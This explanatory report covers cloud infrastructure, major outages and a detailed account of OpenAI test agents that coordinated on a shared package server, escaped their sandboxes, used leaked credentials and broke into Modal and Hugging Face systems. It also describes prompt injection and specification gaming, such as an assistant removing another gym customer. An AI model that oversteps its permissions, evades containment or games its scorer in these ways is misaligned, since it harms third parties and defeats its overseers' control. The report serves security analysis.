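# Hostile AI agents and the resilience of cloud infrastructure

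## How cloud services work and how an AI agent can harm them

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes a shared pool of resources that customers can draw on and hand back with "minimal management effort or service provider interaction". Shops, hospitals and banks rely on such pools, and many AI agents run on them. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through tools, without anyone approving each step.

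During 2025 and 2026, AI agents broke into cloud systems, brought down services they depended on, and acted against other agents, companies and private people. For example, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Readers need a basic idea of how a cloud service works to follow such cases.

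### The path of one request

Suppose a small theatre sells tickets on a website that runs on rented machines, and a visitor opens the page of free seats. The visitor's browser first looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to get a numerical address. It sends its request to that address, where a load balancer passes it to one of several identical copies of the theatre's program, so that the work is spread over several machines. That copy looks up the free seats in a database.

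The database should answer only the theatre's program, so the program presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is asking and what they may do. A permission check compares the credential with the rules the theatre has set, and the list of seats goes back to the visitor. If any one step fails, the whole process fails. For example, if the name lookup fails, nobody can reach the site, even though every server behind it is working.

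The theatre is a tenant, a customer whose programs and data share a provider's machines with those of other customers. Software barriers keep the tenants apart. Many customers run their programs on a cluster, a group of machines that software, usually Kubernetes, manages as a single system.

Everything the visitor set off happened in the data plane, the part of a cloud that does the customers' work, such as running programs and serving files. If the theatre expects a rush and orders five more servers, the order goes to the control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources and decides who may do so. To launch even one server, the control plane at Amazon Web Services (AWS) has to find a physical machine with room, allocate a network connection, prepare a disk, generate credentials and add firewall rules, among other jobs.

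Because control planes have so many parts, they fail more often than data planes, so AWS designs running resources to work without them. A server that is already running keeps running when the control plane is down, and can even restart. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* gives the example of a load balancer, which can keep passing requests under its current settings when the screen for changing them isn't working. AWS calls this static stability.

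Providers also divide their clouds into regions, which are groups of data centres in one geographic area. Each region is divided into availability zones, which are built to fail separately. Each AWS region has at least three zones, all within about 100 kilometres of each other, so data can be copied between them within milliseconds. The zones are still far enough apart, and have separate power supplies, so that one fire or flood should not take out two of them. AWS also staggers its software updates from zone to zone. A theatre with servers in two zones can keep selling tickets if one zone fails.

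The separation has gaps, mostly in the control plane. *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1*, an AWS re:Post guide for customers, lists control planes that serve many regions but sit only in us-east-1, including the one for managing accounts. Creating or deleting a storage container (a "bucket") in any region also depends on us-east-1, because bucket names must be unique worldwide. After the AWS outage of October 2025, the analyst firm theCUBE Research observed that zones do not protect against a fault in something they all share.

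### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

Cloud services already use automation, such as scripts that restart crashed servers. A script follows steps that a programmer wrote, and it stops or reports an error when a step fails. An AI agent chooses its own steps. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software, which gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, reasons about its objective, selects an action and uses the result in its next decision.

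An AI agent's owner can give it a goal without specifying the method. One example is "Minimise downtime for this server", from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agent might restart the server, change its settings or move its work elsewhere, even if nobody had thought of that method beforehand.

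An agent can also use this freedom when something blocks its way. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task in the July tests and often turned to methods that weren't permitted as they kept trying. Those were security tests with some safeguards switched off, so they reveal little about how often commercial products would do the same. The tendency still matters, because an obstacle that would stop a script may prompt an agent to look for a way around it.

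Agents are also easy to multiply. Some can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and an operator can run hundreds of copies at once. If one copy finds a weakness and can share it with the others, they don't need to search for it again. OpenAI concluded that defenders should no longer assume that human attackers' attention and coordination limit an attack.

Outsiders can also exploit this loop. The web pages, emails and documents that an agent reads may contain hidden instructions, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. In the Australian guidance's example, a phishing email could get an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. Baek and colleagues describe the general sequence. The bad input alters the model's reasoning, the model calls a tool as a result, the tool changes some outside system, and the agent then takes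 the changed system as its new starting point. In a plain chatbot, many such failures produce only bad text.

It is still partly an open question how much of this calls for new defences. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that those who answered NIST widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, and agreed just as widely that the basic principles of security still apply once adapted. One of those principles is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Another is isolation, often in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Permissions show why adaptation is needed. Checking them once, at start-up, may be adequate for a script that does the same thing every night, but not for an agent that can change its plan ten minutes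 later.

### Harm to agents, firms and individuals

In this report, a hostile interaction is one in which an agent acts against the interests of another agent, a firm or a person without their consent, whether or not anyone intended harm. A seller's agent might plant an instruction that leads a buyer's agent to accept a bad price. An agent might break into a company's servers or overload them. It might also harm a person who has never used an AI agent and does not know that one is involved. When NIST asked how firms manage the risks between agents and their counterparties, it gave a similar list, which included other agents, web services and servers, and people who are not using the agent.

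Researchers understand some of these relations better than others. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and published materials for others to inspect. Most of the evidence concerned single agents, with less on complex groups of agents. The sample is only a selection of the research, so more work on complex groups may exist outside it.

The definition leaves out malice because an agent can do damage without it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued an alert about an AI assistant that, according to ABC News, had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place in a class. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Security specialists call this specification gaming, which means that an agent meets its goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose.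 The agencies' guidance gives a cloud example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot. NIST treats such behaviour as a separate category of risk. Even a model that no attacker has tampered with may threaten the secrecy or correctness of data, or the availability of a service.

The person who lost a place on the waiting list suffered the same harm whether the assistant was hostile or clumsy, and a booking system that let customers cancel only their own reservations would have stopped both a thief and the assistant. One could still object that "hostile" is too strong a word for a clumsy assistant. Intent matters in court, and it matters for prediction, since a human attacker will come back with a new plan after a defeat. But an agent that keeps trying other ways around a barrier also looks much like an attacker to the defender.

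The attacker may be the defender's own software, which makes it harder to draw up a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do, what they want and what must be protected. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure as the fifth most cost-effective project. Some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, as they disclose, so the ranking is best read as informed opinion from people with a stake in it.

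### Five routes to harm

The simplest way to cause harm is resource exhaustion, which means making a service or agent use up its computing capacity, quota or budget. An agent hunting for theatre tickets might reload the page of free seats thousands of times a minute until ordinary visitors cannot get through. If the theatre has set its account to add servers automatically, the site may stay up, but the theatre will have to pay for the extra servers. Agents can also exhaust their own resources. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a group of agents that, because of a small flaw in how they divide work, keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the traffic strains the system.

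An agent can use valid permissions destructively without any break-in. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install updates. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because it has permission to delete them and nothing checks whether the insider is authorized to request it.

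A takeover of the control plane can do more harm, because the control plane can change or delete everything else. An agent with the theatre's administrator credential could delete the servers, the database and any backups in the same account, then create its own administrator account to get back in later. Static stability doesn't prevent this, because it protects running servers when the control plane stops, and a captured control plane still works and executes the attacker's commands.

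An agent could also tamper with shared software. Most companies build their software partly from components that others maintain. If an agent added a few lines of malicious code to a popular payment component, the theatre and a thousand other shops might install them with the next routine update. The agencies' guidance gives an example of how one component can expose a whole system. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool inside a customer-support agent, uses permissions that the agent obtained at start-up, and moves on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. That last step is called lateral movement, which means using access to one system to gain access to others.

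The remaining route is theft of data or credentials. An agent might find the theatre's database key in a file that a programmer published by mistake, and use it to copy the customer list. Keys are easiest to steal when their owners never change them, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. The thief then acts under a trusted name, so detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not detect the intrusion until much later. Attackers often use stolen credentials to gain the access they need for the other routes. They can also get in through a zero-day, a software flaw that is unknown to those who could fix it when it is first exploited, and so has no patch yet.

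How many people suffer depends on the blast radius, which is everything that can be damaged when one component fails or is taken over. Theft and the misuse of valid permissions usually harm one chosen party, such as the firm whose key leaked or the customer who lost a place on the waiting list. Tampering with shared software tends to affect everyone who installs it, unless the attacker writes the code to act against only one victim. Exhaustion and control-plane takeover can harm one party or many. Flooding the theatre's website takes only that site offline, but flooding a name-lookup service shared by thousands of sites could take them all offline. An intruder with the theatre's administrator credential controls only the theatre's account, while an intruder in the provider's own control plane might reach every tenant in a region, or in several regions if they depend on the same control plane.

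### Who secures what

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of security. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* calls the provider's part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that keeps tenants apart. The customer is always responsible for its own data and for deciding who may use it.

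The boundary between those two depends on the kind of service. A customer who rents a bare virtual server has to update its operating system, secure the programs on it and configure its firewall. A customer who rents a ready-made storage or database service leaves the operating system and the platform to AWS, but still has to classify the data, choose the encryption options and set the permissions. AWS and its customers share some duties. For example, AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure, and customers fix flaws in the systems they install on top.

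AWS divides responsibility for resilience in a similar way. It provides the zones, but customers who rent virtual servers have to spread them over more than one zone and arrange for failed servers to recover. A theatre that puts everything in a single zone has no other zone to use if that one fails, however well Amazon has built it.

This division leaves the customer with much of the risk from agents. The theatre decides whether its booking agent may only read the list of seats or may also delete the database. If the agent deletes the database with a valid key, Amazon's permission check has worked as designed, because the theatre's rules allowed the deletion.

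## Large outages that no attacker caused

Cloud services regularly fail without an attacker, and ordinary faults have already caused outages on a scale that people fear from attacks. Claims about what a hostile agent could do to a cloud should be compared with that record. Three cases are especially useful: an AWS outage in October 2025, a much smaller AWS interruption that December in which an AI agent may have played a part, and the failure of Microsoft's email service in November 2026.

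### How AWS lost one address

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an AWS database service, lost its entry for the Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that keeps DynamoDB's DNS entries up to date. DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of entries to keep track of its huge, changing set of load balancers, so AWS automated the updates and split the work between two programs.

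The first program, the Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones that each address should point to and how much traffic each should get. The other program, the Enactor, puts the plan into effect by changing the directory entries. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in three availability zones, so that updates can continue if a zone fails. That night two of the copies got in each other's way:

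1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and started working through the addresses. It hit unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now that check was out of date.
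4. The faster Enactor had finished and was running its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that the slow Enactor had just put into force. Every numerical address behind DynamoDB's name disappeared with it.

Programmers call this a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on the order in which two processes act. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a new plan, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. AWS runs three Enactors so that the others can continue if one stops. That redundancy did not help here because no component had stopped, and the accident required two working Enactors.

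### Why so many other services failed

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB at its usual address in the region. These included many of AWS's own services, which keep their records in DynamoDB. Some customers could not sign in to their AWS accounts. People who phoned companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, could not launch new ones because the system that manages the physical machines needed DynamoDB to complete its checks on them.

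Some of the damage spread to other regions. Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, looked up certain users through an identity service in us-east-1, so for about an hour and a half those users could not run queries in any region. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but customers still couldn't open support cases because a subsystem that holds account data was returning wrong responses. AWS had designed the support centre to bypass that subsystem only when it returned errors.

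Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage, consistent with static stability. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep using them, although changes were slow to replicate to and from Virginia.

### Why recovery took far longer than the repair

Engineers found the DNS fault within 50 minutes and had restored the directory entries by 2:25 am, but the outage lasted until 2:20 pm. Repairing the original fault took less than a fifth of the outage. Engineers spent most of the remaining time on problems that the fault had caused in the first few hours.

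The longest delay was in launching servers. The system that manages EC2's physical machines has to keep renewing a lease, or temporary claim, on each one, and EC2 doesn't launch anything on a machine without a lease. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to re-establish them all at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am they began limiting new requests and restarting selected management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

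That success exposed a new backlog of network changes that had been delayed for hours. Each new server needs network settings before it can communicate, so servers launched without a working connection. The load balancers' health checks then failed on healthy equipment, and automation took it out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic failover, which removed still more capacity. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36 am. The network settings caught up an hour later, and EC2 was working normally again at 1:50 pm. Some Redshift customers had to wait until early the next day.

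Retrying failed tasks and removing faulty machines work well for small faults, but in this outage they added work to systems that were already overloaded. Nine days later, an accidental configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, the service through which Microsoft's cloud receives much of its web traffic. According to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's users, the disruption lasted almost nine hours, and the recovery was deliberately gradual to avoid overloading services as they returned. A slow restart can therefore be safer, even when engineers know the cause.

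### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and happened after Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, chose to delete and recreate an environment, the set of resources that a program runs on.

In a reply published the next day, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident at AWS "entirely false".

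These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and it did not mention Kiro by name or deny that an agent had deleted anything. Perhaps an agent chose to delete the environment and a role with excessive permissions let it do so. The disagreement is over which of these counts as the cause.

If the permissions explain everything, as Amazon maintains, the remedy is ordinary least privilege, and it hardly matters whether a person or an agent was using the role. An earlier outage that involved no AI supports this view. In February 2017 an authorised employee was investigating a slow billing system in S3, AWS's storage service, and entered one part of a command incorrectly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command removed more servers than intended.

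If the Financial Times's account is right, the agent's judgement matters too. The S3 employee made a slip while following an established procedure, whereas Kiro, by the newspaper's account, chose a drastic method itself. A company may give an experienced engineer broad permissions because it trusts the engineer not to destroy a live system to solve a small problem. The same permissions are riskier for an agent that might consider this a reasonable fix, so the company should require separate approval for destructive actions, even when the agent's role allows them. Mandatory peer review for access to production systems, one of the safeguards Amazon added afterwards, would help whichever account is right.

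Outsiders can't determine which account is right. AWS commits to publishing a technical summary only after events with broad and significant effects, and in July 2026 the October outage was still the latest on its list. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to defend the product. Both accounts describe a destructive use of valid permissions, and the damage was small. But if the newspaper is right, an AI agent took the decisive step in an outage at the largest cloud provider without any attacker directing it.

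### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

On Thursday 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, lost access to their mailboxes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday to 16:10 UTC on Friday. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) quotes the same duration, 23 hours and 50 minutes, from Microsoft. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on Saturday, after it had cleared the backlog of email.

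*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that within about an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Parts of Teams, SharePoint and the Copilot assistant also failed, mostly where they relied on Exchange. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) lists delayed court cases, a warning from British pharmacists about slower prescriptions, and communication problems at the shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that 15 guests at a German theme park hotel were injured after the outage blocked chlorine alerts.

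The fault was in the gateway, the servers that connections to Exchange Online pass through. In July Microsoft had installed a Windows fix made specifically for those servers. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the defect in the fix as lock contention. When several processor cores need the same resource, a lock makes them take turns, and under heavy load they can spend so much processing time waiting that the machine stops doing useful work. The problem gets worse with more cores, so Microsoft's newest and most powerful servers were the most vulnerable.

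The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. Then, about 15 hours before the outage, an automatic and fairly routine switch moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange uses. Almost 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service at the time. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated problem the day before, but its final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. North American traffic then reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination of conditions within normal limits, and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

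As each server froze, automation sent its traffic to a healthy one, which then froze under the extra load. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the barriers between regions also failed to contain the problem, and that Microsoft's preliminary report did not explain why. Exchange Online was too large to switch to another gateway.

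Microsoft then needed 15 hours to identify the fault and start installing a fix. Its usual tools for undoing a change work on recent updates, but this change was months old. Restarting servers didn't help, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. Automated recovery couldn't handle a failure this broad. Engineers eventually wrote an update that restored the earlier Windows code and brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific.

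On 13 November, Microsoft first publicly attributed the outage to an issue from an earlier network capacity upgrade. It mentioned the July fix only two days later, in the preliminary report. It consistently told customers that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the outage, and that it had no evidence of a security breach. A company has reasons to say this even if it is false, so the detailed account of the defect is better evidence. That account explains the timing, spread and slow recovery without an attacker.

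### Did the rush to patch software contribute?

Other large failures followed within days, which made many people suspicious. On Friday 13 November, a router problem at the US Federal Aviation Administration disrupted aircraft communications and radar data and led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. A few days later, several apps used by United Airlines pilots failed for half an hour. On 17 November a classified network at the US National Security Agency went down, and Apple also had an outage that week. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Apple, Microsoft, United and the aviation agency all blamed technical faults, and that officials ruled out an attack on the classified network.

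Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said officials had looked closely at the other outages of the past week and ruled out cyberattacks. He said they believed the disruptions happened because companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months. Every patch changes a working system, and administrators who have to install more patches have less time to check each one.

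Patching has increased. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*, counted at least 570 fixes in Microsoft's July release, almost triple the record set the month before. Microsoft credited discoveries made with the help of AI. The faulty gateway fix also went out in July, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

The update and the 570 fixes came in the same month, but the connection between them is weak and they may be otherwise unrelated. Microsoft described the update as a fix for its own gateway servers, and has not said publicly that it closed a security hole, let alone one that an AI model had found. The defect was in a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from standard Windows, whereas the 570 fixes were for Windows and other products that customers install.

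Microsoft's account of the failed tests doesn't suggest haste either. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) quotes the company: "Our load testing tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores." The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains that testers usually look for trouble on the oldest and weakest machines, while this bug was most destructive on new ones. The simulated traffic also differed from real traffic. Another month of testing on the same equipment would probably have missed the bug. A less busy team might have noticed that its equipment was unrepresentative, but nobody has published evidence for this.

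Clayton's explanation is no better supported for the other failures. According to a headline cited in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the technology company L3Harris blamed the aviation outage on an incompatibility between two types of router. A patch can create an incompatibility, but so can new equipment. Officials gave no cause for the failure of the classified network. Clayton may be right about the general risk, and intelligence officials may know more than they have published, but nothing in the public record links any of that week's outages to a rushed security patch.

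Slower patching would also increase the risk of a break-in. Microsoft's July release fixed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. A company that tested those fixes for a month before installing them would have been less likely to suffer an accidental outage, but it would have remained exposed to those attacks in the meantime.

### What caused the other large outages of 2026

Haranas attributes the year's major cloud incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limitations and cooling problems, and less to cyberattacks. The incidents include a cooling failure at AWS in the eastern United States, several outages of Anthropic's Claude in August, and a failure of Google's Gemini service.

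A six-hour outage at Cloudflare in February closely resembled the AWS accident. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, lets customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses and announces to other networks where to find them. A clean-up job that should have removed only unused blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. Connections to those addresses timed out. Some of the affected companies may not have realised that Cloudflare was the source, which made diagnosis harder. In both outages, routine clean-up deleted records that were in use, and no check stopped a deletion that was obviously too large.

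Google's London outage in October began when a fault in an underground power cable cut the main supply to a data centre in one of the region's three availability zones. A controller should have handled the loss of power, but it was not set to check both the drop in voltage and the position of the circuit breaker, so power did not return immediately. Google services had problems for about six hours, and the outage disrupted banks, courts and hospitals.

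The exception on the list is a set of outages caused by deliberate attacks on buildings. In March, during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. Customers had to move their work to other data centres. The attacker did not need to get past any software controls to cause these outages.

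### What a hostile agent would need to cause the same damage

The Cost Explorer interruption would be the easiest to reproduce, because an agent would need only a role with permission to delete a live environment. It could get such a role through a stolen credential, or an outsider could use prompt injection to misdirect an agent that already had one. The role's permissions would limit the damage, so narrowing them would reduce the risk, as would requiring a second person's approval.

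Repeating the DynamoDB failure would require access to AWS's internal systems, because customers can't change the entries that the Enactors manage. An intruder who could change them wouldn't need the race condition, since it could remove the address directly. An agent without that access would have to know about the flaw and delay one Enactor at the right moment, which is much less likely. AWS has also disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it fixes the race condition and adds protections against incorrect plans. The most important controls are limits on who can change the entries and a check that rejects an empty one. Cloudflare's outage shows the need for the same kind of check, because an agent with permission to start a clean-up job could have caused it with one bad request.

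The Microsoft outage would be harder for an outsider to cause than it looks, because the gateway normally copes with heavy load, even though anyone can send it traffic. The attacker would have had to find a defect that Microsoft's own tests had missed, in a configuration that outsiders could not install and study, and then add enough load while capacity was low. An agent inside Microsoft's network with authority to move traffic or take servers out of service could have created the load and the low capacity itself, but it would still have needed the defect.

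The AWS and Microsoft outages happened only because several unlikely events coincided. An attacker with enough access could choose when to cause an outage, such as during the busiest hour of the day or a period of maintenance, and could also interfere with the recovery. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could make progress, and then spent hours restarting systems in a careful order. Microsoft's engineers needed 15 hours to find and begin correcting a fault that did not change while they looked for it. An agent that still had access could delete the repaired records again, or disable the tools the engineers were using.

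## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Most of the outages described above would be hard to repeat without inside access. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking part in OpenAI's own security tests gained that kind of access at two companies, though nobody had told them to attack either one. In late June they took over a server inside OpenAI, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it failed. A week later they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

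Two OpenAI models powered the agents. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards for these tests. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

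### Notes on a shared server

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory to run a server that downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on. Many sandboxes used the same credential to access it. The sandboxes had no direct links to each other, but they shared this server.

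The trouble began in May, during training on tasks unrelated to security. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for another way to get the files and tried to make the package server fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

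On 13 May other agents found notes like this and started leaving their own, which turned the server into a message board. The shared credential already let them write to the server, so they did not have to break in. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed the board and some of the forbidden internet access around that time, but the agents kept using both.

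On the same day, agents on an unrelated job found six leaked Hugging Face credentials belonging to other people. They used them to set up a small program on Hugging Face's site that relayed the agents' web requests. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July break-in, which happened six weeks later.

### The takeover and the outage

In June, OpenAI was also running agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how much damage its models could do, so it switches off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking.

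On 26 June, agents working on these tasks found a previously unknown flaw in an old part of the package server that renews credentials. Because of the flaw, the server responded to a forged request for administrator rights by issuing a genuine administrator credential. The agents used it to create their own administrator accounts, then installed extensions that ran their commands on the server. The flaw was in JFrog's software, but the agents got their initial access from a credential that OpenAI had shared among many sandboxes.

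On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were also using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use exhausted the server's resources and made it unavailable, though no agent appears to have intended this. Engineers investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account and the extensions. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Then they started a fresh copy of the server, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked further use of the flaw.

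OpenAI let its security tests resume on 7 July. Its engineers had closed the route agents had used to become administrators, but agents could still write to the server, and the server could still reach the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI had treated the takeover as a flaw in one product and fixed that flaw. The models had not changed, though the takeover was also evidence of how they tend to act when a task is blocked.

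### Leaving the sandbox

The rebuilt server kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. Engineers switched it on early on 6 July, and it rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents used it to open a public bug-tracking page.

On 9 July two agents separately broke through the innermost barrier by taking control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out by exploiting further flaws in the package server, which was exempt from the network block. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the notes for JFrog's corrected release list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

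### How the agents worked together

OpenAI had erased the old message board when it rebuilt the server, but the agents soon created another. On 8 July an agent concluded that its ExploitGym task was impossible because the target program discarded everything the named flaw produced. The agent had seen in the server's records that other agents were at work and had found that it could create folders on the server, so it created one whose name was a request for help.

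Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages in the same way. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The agents on the board divided up the work. The one that started it passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Agents posted "hold" and "veto" messages to stop each other from changing shared files. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the coordination often failed. For example, one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

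Together, the agents could also run experiments that would have been useless to a single agent. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scoring program works. Agents used the board to find others with little budget left and recruit them to submit their answers and leave behind a script that would report on the scoring program. In another experiment, a coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", the permanent loss of the program it needed to finish its task. The agent agreed, partly because it believed it could no longer pass.

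The agents could have cheated without any of this. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get past it, and went to Hugging Face largely to look for information about it.

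### A base at Modal

The package server was a clumsy way to use the internet, and Hugging Face sometimes rejected connections from OpenAI's servers because it took them for bots. The agents found a better way through Modal, a company that rents out computing power. One of Modal's customers was running a program there for CyberGym, a similar set of hacking tests, and anyone on the internet could access the program without a login. On 9 July, agents exploited it and gained full control of the customer's container, the isolated compartment in which the program ran. From there they could run scripts and send any web requests.

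The two companies' records differ on when the agents first had full control. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered a command that the agents ran with full control at 04:01 UTC, while OpenAI's first confirmed case came at 11:34. Hugging Face used logs it retrieved from the container, so it may have seen activity that OpenAI missed.

The security failure was the customer's lack of a login. Modal's own controls kept the agents inside the container, so they never reached Modal's systems or those of other customers. Modal has confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

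### Getting into Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It could use them to upload files from their owners' accounts, and it posted the credentials on the message board for others to use. Some of the datasets that the agents wanted were open only to people the owner had approved. This restriction mostly worked, and only a few of the agents' requests succeeded.

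An ordinary user's credential was enough to reach Hugging Face's internal systems because the company automatically processes the datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset designed to confuse the worker, the program that processes it. The worker returned some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. At this stage the agents could read files but not run commands. About eleven hours later, another agent used a different flaw, in how workers fill in templates, to run its own code on a worker.

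In both cases, a worker treated part of a stranger's file as instructions. Hugging Face had also put production credentials where the workers could read them, so a flaw in one program exposed other systems. Without those credentials, the agents would have had a much harder time getting further.

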